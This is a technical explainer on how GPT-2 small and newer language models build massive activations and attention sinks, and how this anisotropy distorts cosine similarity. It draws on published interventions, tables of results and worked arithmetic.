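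They also replaced each value with its rank among the 768 and correlated the ranks. This improved the results at every layer, though often by less than standardising did. Unlike standardising, it needs no sample for estimating means. The largest value counts only as rank 768, whether it is 30 or 3,000, so one coordinate can add at most 0.004 to the correlation.

Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, give exact figures for GPT-2 on a related task. They averaged each word's vectors over 50 to 200 sentences, used the averages as input to a small recurrent network, and trained that network to predict how similar people had judged two sentences to be. The figures are correlations with the human ratings:

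| Layer | Raw vectors | Standardised | Top components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 0.763 | 0.811 | 0.786 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.820 | 0.812 |
| 3 | 0.388 | 0.818 | 0.795 |
| 7 | 0.252 | 0.822 | 0.806 |
| 11 | 0.353 | 0.809 | 0.688 |
| 12 | 0.274 | 0.802 | 0.470 |

The raw score falls by almost half at layer 3, where the massive value appears. The standardised score hardly changes from layer to layer, which is strong evidence that the decline comes from scale rather than lost information. This does not test cosine similarity, because a trained network could in principle learn to ignore a large coordinate. The network still did badly on raw vectors, which suggests that extreme values also interfere with training.

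Averaging a word's vectors across sentences may add to the distortion. If a word comes first in 5% of the sentences that contain it, those occurrences add 150 to its average value in coordinate 447 between blocks 3 and 11. The raw averaged vectors would then partly reflect how often each word comes first in a sentence.

The effect varies by task. Sajjad and colleagues found that standardising the vectors in layer 12 raised accuracy from 63.8% to 79.6% on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question. On sentiment classification, standardising added only 3.4 points to the 84.7% accuracy of the raw vectors.

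### Whole sentences and newer models

Averaging over tokens makes the distortion worse, because it shrinks what differs between tokens and keeps what they share. In the made-up example, the average of ten unrelated vectors still has 50 in the last coordinate, but the variance of the others falls to a tenth. Two such averages have a similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.77 for two single vectors. The blog post *GPT-2's Anisotropic Antics* shows the same effect in the real model. It compares the average token vector of a sentence about evolution with that of a sentence about cooking mushrooms, and reports a similarity above 0.96 in most layers and 0.998 in the last. Replacing the evolution sentence with "abcdef" raised the similarity further.

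Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models. GPT-2 was the most extreme, with a single coordinate holding 41% of its variance and pairs of random sentences having an average similarity of 0.996. Among newer models, the largest coordinate held 15% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 3% in Mistral-7B. In most models trained specifically to compare texts, it held less than 1%.

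The larger this share, the more the best alternative measure tended to outperform cosine similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the 19 models. Rank-based measures and measures that add up absolute differences outperformed cosine on the nine models with the most concentrated variance, while no alternative helped noticeably on the other ten. For GPT-2, the best alternative raised the correlation with the datasets' similarity labels by 0.148, or 59%. Scaling all vectors to the same length made almost no difference, so the problem comes from their directions.

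Parupudi then removed ten principal components from each model. In GPT-2, the advantage of the best alternative fell from 0.148 to 0.016, but it was 0.21 when ten random directions were removed instead. This is good evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem, although removing them also removes any useful information they contain. The same method failed, however, in the test by Timkey and van Schijndel. They compared averages of one word's vectors over many sentences, while Parupudi compared averages of different words' vectors within one sentence, so the dominant directions may differ. The evidence for standardising and ranking in GPT-2 is stronger because they helped in both kinds of test where researchers tried them.

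### Is anisotropy a defect?

Many researchers at first treated anisotropy as a flaw that training should prevent, and Ethayarajh proposed adding a penalty for it to the training objective. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews later reasons to doubt this view. Some measures of isotropy proved unreliable. Spreading vectors perfectly evenly can conflict with clustering similar items, and in some experiments models benefited from keeping or increasing their anisotropy. Godey and colleagues argued in 2024 that self-attention produces anisotropy regardless of the training objective. Others attribute it to training, particularly to using one matrix to both embed and score tokens, as GPT-2 does.

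Bernas and colleagues favour an explanation based on word frequency. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of language models, the embeddings of common tokens moved less later in training than those of rare tokens (movement had a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency). They argue that this hides the curved parts of the space and favours a few straight directions. Their account concerns directions in general, so it does not explain why GPT-2's largest values fall on single coordinates.

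For massive activations, part of the answer is pure geometry. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one very long vector forces a whole text's vectors towards a single direction. They define anisotropy as the share of the total squared length that lies along the best single direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the summed squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the share of R that already points along the first token's direction. Then

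anisotropy ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

This holds because the first token's own direction captures all of M and a share α of R, and the best direction must capture at least as much.

Their experiments cover models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters and don't include GPT-2, but the inequality holds for any set of vectors. If a text of 128 tokens has one value of 3,000 at the first position, and the other tokens have a standard deviation of 5 per coordinate, then M is 9 million and R is about 2.4 million. At least 79% of the squared length then lies along one direction, even if the other 127 vectors are unrelated. The average cosine similarity of the same text could still be close to zero, because few pairs include the first token. Two papers can therefore correctly report opposite levels of anisotropy for the same vectors if one measures the share of squared length along one direction and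 the other measures average cosine similarity.

Similar patterns occur in models other than GPT-2. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found rogue dimensions and an average cosine similarity of 0.46 in wav2vec2, a speech model. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) found that isotropy collapsed at layer 11 of a DNA sequence model, where the lengths of the largest vectors jumped, and therefore used vectors from layer 10. *Lost in State Space* (2026) measured a similarity of 0.9999 in the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model without attention, so high similarity does not by itself show that a model has an attention sink. Anisotropy also varies widely among recent models. In *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which compared six large models, the embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times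 as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model.

Some researchers now measure anisotropy in each layer before they rely on cosine similarity. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses both the average cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs and the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. In the made-up example, this ratio is 50/57, or about 0.88, and its square is 0.77, the cosine similarity of unrelated vectors. Both measures can reveal a shared direction, but only the coordinate-by-coordinate sum shows whether it comes from three coordinates or all 768.

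## How does the first position come to attract attention?

GPT-2 small turns its first position into an attention sink in three steps. Early MLPs convert the first position embedding into a few very large values. LayerNorm then shrinks the rest of the vector to almost nothing, so the first position has nearly the same key in every text. That key tends to align with the query bias, which raises the first position's attention score for every later token.

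Ran-Milo and colleagues traced this circuit in the released model. They took 100 texts each from SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks), and cut every text to 40 tokens. Tokens 21 to 40 gave the first position an average attention weight of 0.563 across all heads in blocks 4 to 11. The average would have been 0.034 if each token had spread its attention evenly over all the positions available to it.

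The analysis excludes the first three blocks and the last one because earlier research had found weaker sinks there. Block 4 is a natural starting point, since the value of about 3,000 in coordinate 447 appears at the end of block 3 and the attention layer in block 4 is the first to receive it.

### An unusual position embedding

The first position embedding already stands out before any block has run. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied block 1 of GPT-2 small using only its weights. They found that the variance across a position embedding's coordinates is about the same at nearly every position, but exceptionally high at the first and exceptionally low at the last. They suspect that the last embedding is undertrained, because GPT-2 never had to predict a 1,025th token.

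The high variance affects attention in block 1 because LayerNorm divides by it. Part of the score that position j receives depends only on its position embedding p_j and has the form

(b · p_j) / σ_j

Here b is the query bias carried back through the key weights, and σ_j is the standard deviation of the sum of the token and position embeddings. At the first position b · p_j is negative, so dividing it by a large σ_j brings it closer to zero. With made-up numbers, dividing −20 by 4 instead of 1 raises the score from −20 to −5. Kamoda and colleagues describe this as an if-then condition built into LayerNorm that raises a token's score if it is in first position.

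The resulting sink in block 1 is weak. The same analysis shows that other position terms favour nearby tokens. In a long text, those tokens can outscore the first position, and softmax then gives it little weight. The sink in the middle blocks is far more persistent and depends on how the MLPs transform the embedding.

### The effective positional encoding

Ran-Milo and colleagues use the effective positional encoding to isolate what the first MLP does with a position. As a formula, it is

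EPE_i = p_i + MLP₁(p_i)

where MLP₁ is the MLP of block 1.

An MLP is nonlinear, so its output for a token and a position together differs from the sum of its outputs for each. The definition therefore needs a check. For real tokens with embedding e, Ran-Milo and colleagues ran the same step with and without the position embedding and took the difference:

N_i = [e + p_i + MLP₁(e + p_i)] − [e + MLP₁(e)]

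The median cosine similarity between EPE_i and N_i was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first. So the encoding captures almost exactly what position adds when only the MLP is involved.

The real block 1 also contains attention and LayerNorm. When they included both, the median cosine at the first position fell to 0.76, and 80% of texts lay between 0.67 and 0.80. The comparison makes sense only at the first position, where attention has no other tokens to mix in. At a cosine of 0.76, about 58% of the squared length of the real contribution lies along the effective encoding, which is far more than chance in 768 dimensions but leaves about 42% unaccounted for. Three coordinates also dominate the encoding, so the cosine mostly measures whether those three agree and captures little about the other 765. This matters less for explaining the sink, because the rest of the mechanism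 depends mainly on those three.

### Which layer produces the value of 3,000?

Published accounts seem to disagree about where the growth happens. Ran-Milo and colleagues point to the MLP of the first block, while measurements of coordinate 447 itself point to the MLP of "layer 2". *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* attributes the largest growth to attention in "layer 3".

The "layer 2" measurements use the code's numbering, which starts at 0, so they refer to block 3. Two results from the previous section support this reading. Between blocks 2 and 3, three coordinates come to dominate Euclidean distance in Timkey and van Schijndel's data, and the raw vectors tested by Sajjad and colleagues become much less useful.

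The attention result is from a different model, the 24-block GPT-2 Medium. The plot behind it shows the length of the first-position vector jumping from about 500 to 3,600. Attention can cause such a jump because the first token attends only to itself, with a weight of one. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear map of the normalised vector plus a constant, which can write a large value as well as an MLP can. GPT-2 Medium may have learned to use attention where GPT-2 small uses an MLP. The finding gives no reason to doubt the measurements on the small model.

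That leaves blocks 1 and 3, and the two accounts are compatible if block 3's MLP responds to a pattern that block 1's MLP writes. Coordinates 138, 378 and 447 stand out in this pattern, although coordinate 447 is still modest in absolute terms. When the first-position vector carries the pattern, block 3's MLP adds nearly all of the 3,000. Ran-Milo and colleagues identified the three coordinates by comparing them with others in the same vector, so their result doesn't require large absolute values after block 1.

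One of their interventions supports the relay. When they altered the pattern immediately after block 1's MLP and left the later blocks intact, the sink almost vanished. They did not report whether coordinate 447 still reached 3,000 afterwards, which would have settled the matter. They also observed that later MLPs process the position signal in a similar way "though more weakly", which is hard to reconcile with block 3 adding most of the value. Perhaps they mean how later MLPs respond to the position signal, rather than how much each one adds to the residual stream on real text.

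In block 3, only a few of the MLP's 3,072 neurons respond strongly to the first position. Their output weights into coordinate 447 are large and mostly match the signs of the neurons' activity, so their contributions add up instead of cancelling. The MLP's output bias pushes the coordinate in the same direction. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, would normally keep weights from growing this large unless the training signal kept pushing them up.

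### What LayerNorm leaves of the vector

LayerNorm normalizes the residual stream before it reaches any attention head, so the raw value of 3,000 never enters an attention score. For a vector with 3,000 in one coordinate and zero in the other 767, LayerNorm subtracts a mean of about 3.9 and divides by a standard deviation of about 108. Before the learned gain and bias, the large entry becomes (3,000 − 3.9)/108, or about 27.7, and each zero becomes about −0.04.

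Real first-position vectors also have other contents. The table shows what happens if the other 767 coordinates have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, for three sizes of the large entry:

| Large entry | Divisor | Large entry after normalisation | What a difference of 10 in another coordinate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 11.9 | 25.1 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 108 | 27.7 | 0.09 |

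Increasing the large coordinate from 300 to 3,000 barely changes its value after normalisation, which is already close to the maximum of √768, but it shrinks everything else by another factor of nine. The extra size therefore mainly erases whatever the first word contributed to the vector.

The key is the normalised vector multiplied by the key weights. If coordinate 447 is about 27.7 and the rest are close to zero, the key is approximately

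k_1 ≈ 27.7 · g_447 · W_K[447] + constant

where g_447 is LayerNorm's gain and W_K[447] is the row of 64 key weights that reads coordinate 447. The constant comes from LayerNorm's bias and the key bias, neither of which depends on the text. If coordinates 138 and 378 are also large at that point, the key is a fixed mix of three rows. Either way, it is nearly the same for every text.

Sun and colleagues observed the same step directly in LLaMA2-7B, a larger model from Meta. After normalisation, the vectors of tokens with massive activations had two clearly non-zero entries, and the rest were close to zero.

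### The query bias and the score

A nearly constant key is easy to recognise, but it attracts attention only if queries match it. The attention score has four terms, and softmax cancels the two that contain the key bias. The remaining terms are the match between the contents of the two tokens, (n_i W_Q)·(n_j W_K), and the query bias term, b_Q·(n_j W_K).

Ran-Milo and colleagues call the query bias term a source-agnostic shift, because it does not depend on which token is attending. It is a sum over coordinates:

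shift_j = sum over d of n_j,d · c_d,  with c_d = b_Q · W_K[d]

At the first position, almost all of n_j is in one to three coordinates, so the shift depends on whether c_d is large in the same coordinates. Over all heads in blocks 4 to 11, the size of c_d is indeed systematically larger for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 than for the other 765. The shift is therefore far larger at the first position than at other positions, and the two distributions are clearly separated.

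They also tested whether position accounts for this alignment. For each head and position, they passed the effective positional encoding through the key weights and computed the cosine between the result and the query bias. The cosines were strongly positive for the first position and negative for the others. The query bias therefore raises the first position's score and tends to lower the others.

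It takes a surprisingly small advantage to produce the measured attention. The 40th token of a text can attend to 40 positions. If 39 of them have a score of 0 and the first has 3.9, the first position receives

e^3.9 / (e^3.9 + 39) ≈ 49.4 / 88.4 ≈ 0.56

GPT-2 divides attention scores by 8, so this corresponds to an advantage of about 31 before scaling. If coordinate 447 is 27.7 and the gain is 1, a c_447 of about 1.1 would account for all of it. These figures are illustrative, and real heads differ. The measured 0.563 is an average, so it may combine heads that give the first position nearly all their attention with heads that give it little.

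The same advantage gives the first position a smaller share of attention in a longer text. Against 499 other positions that all score the same, an advantage of 3.9 gives it only 9%, and keeping its share at 56% against 1,023 takes an advantage of about 7.2. Ran-Milo and colleagues found qualitatively equivalent results at other lengths, but their published figures cover 40 tokens, about 4% of the maximum the model can process.

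### A small push on coordinate 447

If the key depends mostly on coordinate 447, changing that coordinate should change attention in a predictable direction. A test on GPT-2 small raised or lowered coordinate 447 of the first position by 0.1 directly after LayerNorm, using one short sentence with a start token in front. In blocks 5 to 12, raising the coordinate increased attention to the first position for 99.9% of combinations of head and later position, and lowering it had the opposite effect.

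Changing the coordinate after LayerNorm isolates that coordinate's effect. Changing it before LayerNorm would also alter the mean and the divisor, which would change every other coordinate.

The arithmetic shows what the result means. Adding δ to the normalised coordinate changes token i's score for the first position by

δ · (q_i · W_K[447]) / 8

where q_i is the full query, including its bias. Attention to the first position rises exactly when q_i · W_K[447] is positive. The test therefore establishes that nearly every query in those blocks points to the same side of one particular direction. A separate look at the queries confirmed this and found a similar pattern for a longer text about a traveller. But a step of 0.1 is tiny next to a value of about 27.7, so the test reveals the sign of the effect and says little about how much attention would remain without the coordinate. It also rests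 on a single sentence, with perhaps a thousand combinations of head and position.

One head in block 8 fits this explanation even though most of its queries have a positive dot product with the row for coordinate 447 and a negative one with the first position's complete key. The first position's key is unusually short in the middle blocks, so adding the key bias can reverse its direction. The bias adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, so softmax cancels it and attention does not change. The first position's score is negative in that head, but the other scores are even lower.

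### Ten conditions

To test the circuit more strictly, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one component at a time and measured attention to the first position again. The table lists all ten conditions, including the unmodified model.

| Condition | Attention to first position | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.563 | 100% |
| First position embedding replaced by the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
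| Effective encodings of positions one and two swapped | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| All position embeddings removed | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Query bias set to zero in every block | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 set to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Raw position embeddings swapped instead of effective ones | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Embedding of the first token set to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
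| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 | 100% |

In GPT-2 small, the sink depends on the position, so any word in the first position becomes the sink. The clearest evidence is that deleting the first word's embedding changes almost nothing, while replacing the first position embedding with the second reduces the attention on the first position to 0.017, half of what it would get if attention were even.

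The swap tests whether the MLP's version of the position signal is what counts. Let m₁ and m₂ be the outputs of block 1's MLP at the first two positions, and u₁ and u₂ the directions of their effective encodings, scaled to length 1. The amount of the first direction in the first output is α = m₁ · u₁. The swap then replaces

m₁ with m₁ − αu₁ + αu₂
m₂ with m₂ + αu₁ − αu₂

This exchanges the directions while using the same amount of each. Attention to the first position dropped to 0.035, almost exactly what it would get if attention were spread evenly. Swapping with other positions gave similar results. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that the signal controls where the sink is, but they report average attention only for the first position. A figure for how much attention the second position gained would have been stronger evidence that the swap moves the sink and doesn't just destroy it.

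The matching control swaps the directions of the raw position embeddings, and it also operates on the output of the first MLP. If that output contains little of the raw embedding's direction, α is small and the swap changes little. The control shows that later blocks don't depend on the raw direction within the MLP's output, but it doesn't show that the raw embedding is unimportant, since the whole process starts from it.

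### The part of the sink that remains

None of the interventions on the query bias, the MLPs or the key weights removes the sink. The first position still gets about seven times its even share of attention without the query bias, and about eleven times without the key weights for the three extreme coordinates. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that secondary causes must be involved and leave them to future work.

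Some candidates follow from the structure of the model, because queries contain constants other than the query bias. LayerNorm adds a learned bias to every vector, and the query weights convert it into a fixed term in every query. If the intervention zeroed only the stored query bias, this term remained. Vectors at later positions also resemble one another, with cosine similarities above 0.5 in the sentence from the scaling test, so their shared component gives their queries a common direction. A head could use either constant in the same way as the query bias.

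The result for the key weights is more puzzling. LayerNorm leaves hardly anything in the first position's vector besides the extreme coordinates, so a head that cannot read those coordinates should have almost nothing to attend to. A likely answer is that an almost empty key can still win. Suppose that a head can no longer read the extreme coordinates and that the first position therefore scores about 0, apart from constants that softmax cancels. If the other positions score −3 on average, the first position still receives

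1 / (1 + 39 · e^−3) ≈ 0.34

of the 40th token's attention. The keys of later positions do tend to point away from the queries, so negative scores are plausible. Sun and colleagues describe a similar pattern in LLaMA2-7B, where most scores between ordinary tokens are negative and scores for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive.

On this reading, the massive value adds a component that queries match and shrinks the components that would otherwise lower the score. Zeroing the key weights removes only the first effect, which would explain why it reduces the sink by only a third. Nobody has tested this explanation directly in GPT-2 small.

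The model without MLPs is harder to interpret. It retains half of the sink even though block 3's MLP can no longer write its value of 3,000. Perhaps the high variance of the first position embedding produces a weaker version of the same effect. But skipping every MLP damages the model so much that its attention patterns may have little to do with how the intact model works. All the interventions share this weakness to some degree, because changing an early block alters the input to every later one. The reported error margins are small, at most 0.015, but they only measure variation between texts, not these side effects.

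The evidence also comes from one set of final weights, so it doesn't show when the circuit formed during training, or whether the query bias adapted to the large coordinates or they adapted to it. Explaining what the model gains from a sink would require a different kind of evidence.

### How other models build the same values

Most newer models lack parts of this circuit. Llama models have no query bias, and they encode position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding a learned vector to the input embedding. They still have massive activations and attention sinks, so the GPT-2 circuit is one of several ways to produce them.

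Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the process in the Llama and Qwen families in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early parts of the network, usually MLPs, write the massive values, and one or a few late parts cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. The MLP that writes the massive values is in the second layer in Llama 2 7B, the fourth in Llama 2 13B and the seventh in Qwen3 8B.

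The MLPs in these models differ from GPT-2's. They compute two sets of intermediate values from the same input and multiply them together, so the output can grow with the square of the input. For the extreme coordinates in Llama 2 7B, the output is approximately

output_k ≈ λ_k · (s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a trigger direction and λ_k is a very large constant. An input that aligns twice as well with s produces four times the output. All the extreme coordinates share nearly the same trigger direction, which is why they become large together and in fixed proportions.

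A model without a position embedding can still distinguish the first token because of the causal mask. Since the first token attends only to itself, early attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector towards the trigger direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, and in Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 developed massive activations. Across models, the exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. Full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations later in a text because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves, much like a first token.

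The multiplication isn't essential, however. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, the largest value was 3,818 with the standard Llama design and 3,369 with a GPT-2-style MLP. It was 688 with a single linear layer in place of the MLP, and 637 with attention only. Those last two versions built up their values over many layers, whereas both kinds of nonlinear MLP could produce theirs in a single step, as block 3 does in GPT-2 small.

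Increasing an already very large value also has less and less effect there, as the LayerNorm arithmetic suggests. When they trained the model without weight decay, its largest value rose to 12,275, but the share of attention that behaved as a sink fell from 46.0% to 33.8% on their measure. This is only indirect evidence, because turning off weight decay changes much else in training, but it fits the idea that a value in the low thousands is already enough.

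Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, argue that massive activations emerge in one particular layer of each model. They found such a layer in ten models, between layer 2 and layer 7. For Qwen3-8B, it is the layer that Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified. In Qwen3-4B, they found that the learned gains of the normalisation step before the MLP amplify the first token more than others, and the MLP then amplifies the result much further. Removing the normalisation step made the massive activation much smaller but did not eliminate it. Removing the MLP left a large value that faded in deeper layers.

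GPT-2 small was not among their models, but block 3 fits the description reasonably well if the pattern from block 1 counts as preparation. The rule does not hold in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, where the value rises gradually across every layer. Gemma 2 normalises the output of each part before adding it to the stream, which limits how much a single layer can contribute. This may be why the value needs many layers to reach a similar size.

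In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues also observed an attention sink in the same layer whose MLP produces the massive activation. Attention runs before the MLP, so the massive value cannot have caused that sink. They suggest that the first token's vector already has a fixed direction by then and that the MLP only makes it larger. Something similar may happen in GPT-2 small, where the first position embedding is distinctive before block 1 and part of the sink remains without any MLPs.

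## Why do attention heads attend to a position that tells them nothing?

An attention head's softmax weights sum to one, so the head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add. It does the least harm by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero, because it then writes almost nothing to the residual stream. The most common explanation of attention sinks is that they provide such a token. Attending to the first position would then be a no-op, an operation that does nothing.

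A head's output at token i is a weighted average, so we can split off the part that comes from the first position:

output_i = a_i · u + (1 − a_i) · r_i

Here a_i is the weight on the first position, and u is what the head would write if it attended only there. The vector r_i is what the head would write if it gave the first position no weight and kept the relative weights of the other tokens. If u is near zero, raising a_i shrinks the head's output without changing the balance among the other tokens. At a_i = 0.95, the head writes about 5% of r_i.

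### Short values and "null" attention

The first position of GPT-2 small meets this condition. In the middle blocks, its value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens.

The short values must come from what the model learned, either in LayerNorm's gains or in the value weights. Before the gain and bias, LayerNorm gives every token's vector the same length. If the 768 rows of a head's value matrix were also equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, a vector concentrated on coordinate 447 would produce a value about as long as any other token's.

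Larger models show the same combination. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2025) found that the first token of LLaMA3-8B has a far longer residual stream vector than other tokens but much shorter keys and values. Its key attracts attention despite being short because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

Researchers noticed this pattern in GPT-2 small years before anyone called it a sink. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), Vig and Belinkov ran 10,000 Wikipedia sentences through the model to see which heads' attention follows grammar. On average, 57% of all attention went to the first token, and some heads gave it more than 97%. If attention were spread evenly, the first token would get about 14% in a sentence of 28 tokens, roughly the average length. Tokens seemed to attend to the first token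 by default when there was nothing relevant elsewhere for a head to attend to, so Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and left it out of their analysis.

Vig and Belinkov give the example of head 6 in block 9, which attends to earlier items in a list. They separately displayed the 64 products that add up to each of its attention scores. Some products raised attention to the list items, while a different one raised attention to the first token. This is only one head on one text, but we would expect this if the head had a separate mechanism for attending to the first token when there are no list items to attend to.

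### Neurons that turn heads down

If attention to the first position controls how much a head contributes, other parts of the model should be able to adjust that attention. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for individual MLP neurons that do this. They studied Stanford's 24-block replica of GPT-2 medium, so their figures do not directly describe GPT-2 small.

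They first checked that the first position was a suitable target. For each head, they compared the length of the vector it writes when it attends only to the first token with the average length for other tokens. In the median head, the first token's vector was 19.4 times shorter. If such a head's normal output had length 1 and it put 95% of its attention on the first token, the formula above would give a constant part of length about 0.05 and a text-dependent part of about the same length. The head would write very little, and about half of that would be a fixed vector.

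To find neurons that control this, they gave every pair of neuron and head a score:

h = (W_Q w_out) · k_1

Here w_out is the direction in which the neuron writes to the stream, scaled to length 1, W_Q is the head's query matrix, and k_1 is the first token's key. When active, a neuron with a positive score pushes queries towards the first token's key, which should reduce the head's output. A neuron with a negative score should increase it.

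The score leaves out LayerNorm and everything else in the residual stream, so Gurnee and colleagues tested high-scoring neuron-head pairs by path ablation. They deleted one neuron's contribution from the input of one head at one token, leaving it in place everywhere else. They sampled tokens only from the second half of each text because short contexts can give misleading results. For the highest-scoring neuron in block 5 and head 0 in block 6, deleting a positive activation lowered attention to the first token and increased the norm of the head's output. They showed five more pairs in which the neuron strengthens or weakens the head's output, including three neurons in block 15 that act on the same head in block 16.

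This is the most direct evidence that a GPT-2 model uses the first position as a switch, because the intervention changed both the attention and the size of the output in the predicted direction. But we can't estimate from six hand-picked pairs how much of the variation in first-token attention comes from such neurons. The size of a head's output could also depend on many small contributions, with no single dominant neuron.

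### Active and dormant heads

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) uses a task small enough to show how training produces a no-op. In this task, called Bigram-Backcopy, each text begins with a start token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. Most characters depend only on the one before them, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger.

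In a model with one block and one attention head, the MLP learned to make the ordinary predictions, which need no information from earlier in the text, and the head learned to do the copying. At the three triggers, the head attended to the preceding character. At all other characters it attended mostly to the start token, whose value vector was the shortest in the text. Removing the attention output ruined the copying but did not affect the ordinary predictions. Guo and colleagues call such a head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

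They also worked out why training makes the sink stronger even after the model has solved the task. They simplified the model so that its output scores at an ordinary character are

log p + (e^α · β + S) / (e^α + M)

The MLP already supplies the correct probabilities, given by the vector p. M is the number of ordinary tokens, each with an attention score of 0, and S is the sum of their value vectors. The start token has attention score α and value vector β. Since log p is already right, anything attention adds to it makes the prediction worse, unless it adds the same amount to every character's logit.

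If β is a harmless constant, the remaining error is roughly proportional to e^−α. The loss grows with the square of the error, so the gradient on α shrinks like e^−2α, and α grows as half the logarithm of training time. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000 it would rise by about 1.15. A large α also increases the gradient on β, which pushes β towards the harmless constant. The shorter value makes the token a better sink, which in turn shortens the value further. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement.

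As they acknowledge, the loss is also minimal for a small α if β exactly cancels the contributions of the other tokens. But the derivation treats the character counts as fixed. In real texts they vary, so a constant β cannot always cancel those contributions. This is probably why the trained models ended up with a large α.

Large models behave similarly. In Llama 2 7B, Guo and colleagues found a head in the 17th layer that spreads its attention across the text in computer code but gives almost all of it to the first token in Wikipedia text. Setting the head's output to zero made predictions clearly worse on code but barely changed them on Wikipedia. They also examined OLMo-7B, an open model, at different points in training. Attention to the sink tokens in the 25th layer rose quickly to between 90% and 100%, and their value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

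The Llama test is strong evidence for dormancy because it measures what the head contributes as well as where it attends. A comparable test in GPT-2 small would ablate a head separately on texts where it attends to the first position and on texts where it doesn't.

### A task that requires a sink

The toy task shows that training can produce a sink, but not whether a model could solve the task without one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that for one simple task, every accurate softmax model needs a sink, however it was trained.

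Each text has a start token, one trigger at a random position and otherwise ordinary tokens. Three coordinates of each token mark its type. The rest hold independent random content, except at the start token, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token, and everywhere else it must output zero. Ran-Milo measures a model by its worst error on any text.

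According to the theorem, a model with one attention layer and low enough error must put almost all its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger. More precisely, for any small ε and δ, there is an error level below which the attention weights on the start token at these positions are all at least 1 − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

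1. Suppose that an accurate model often gives a noticeable share of attention to ordinary tokens at positions where its output must be zero. The value matrix must then turn many ordinary tokens into vectors close to zero.
2. Among these tokens there are two, z and z′, that differ clearly in one content coordinate and match in all the others.
3. Consider two short texts that consist of the start token, then z or z′, then the same trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between z and z′.
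4. The model's outputs cannot differ in that way. The start token and z or z′ contribute almost nothing, so the output can vary only along the direction of the trigger's own value vector. One can choose the differing coordinate so that it does not lie along this direction.

The head uses the content of ordinary tokens at the trigger, so the value matrix has to preserve that content. Attention to those tokens therefore always writes something, which leaves only the start token as a safe target.

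With several layers, the guarantee is weaker. At least one layer must have a sink at one or more positions before or after the trigger. In Ran-Milo's experiments with texts of 16 tokens, all heads developed sinks in a model with two layers and two heads per layer. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer gave the start token almost no attention.

It is unclear how far the theorem applies to GPT-2 small, because it covers models without MLPs, biases or LayerNorm, and real heads can tolerate small errors. GPT-2 was also trained without a start token, so its first position normally holds a word with content. But the value of 3,000 in coordinate 447 makes LayerNorm erase nearly all of that content, so the model seems to turn an ordinary first word into the empty token that the theorem requires.

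The task resembles what some real heads do. For example, Ran-Milo points to a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. The theorem doesn't prove that most heads in a language model work this way, and a head that always has something useful to copy would not need a sink.

### The sink as a learned bias

Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a "key bias", meaning an additional key alongside those of real tokens that absorbs the attention they don't receive. GPT-2's first position fits this description well, since its key is nearly the same in every text. This "key bias" is different from GPT-2's own key bias b_K, which softmax cancels.

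They tested the idea by giving models such a key explicitly. Each head received an extra learned key k* that belonged to no token, with a value fixed at zero:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / (exp(q_i · k* / √d) + sum of exp(q_i · k_m / √d) over all m ≤ i)

where d is the length of the keys. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key, and performance stayed about the same. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* also reports the controls. An extra value without an extra key had no effect on the sink. When all heads in a layer had to share one extra key and value, the sink tended to return to the first token, perhaps because one key could not match the different queries of all the heads.

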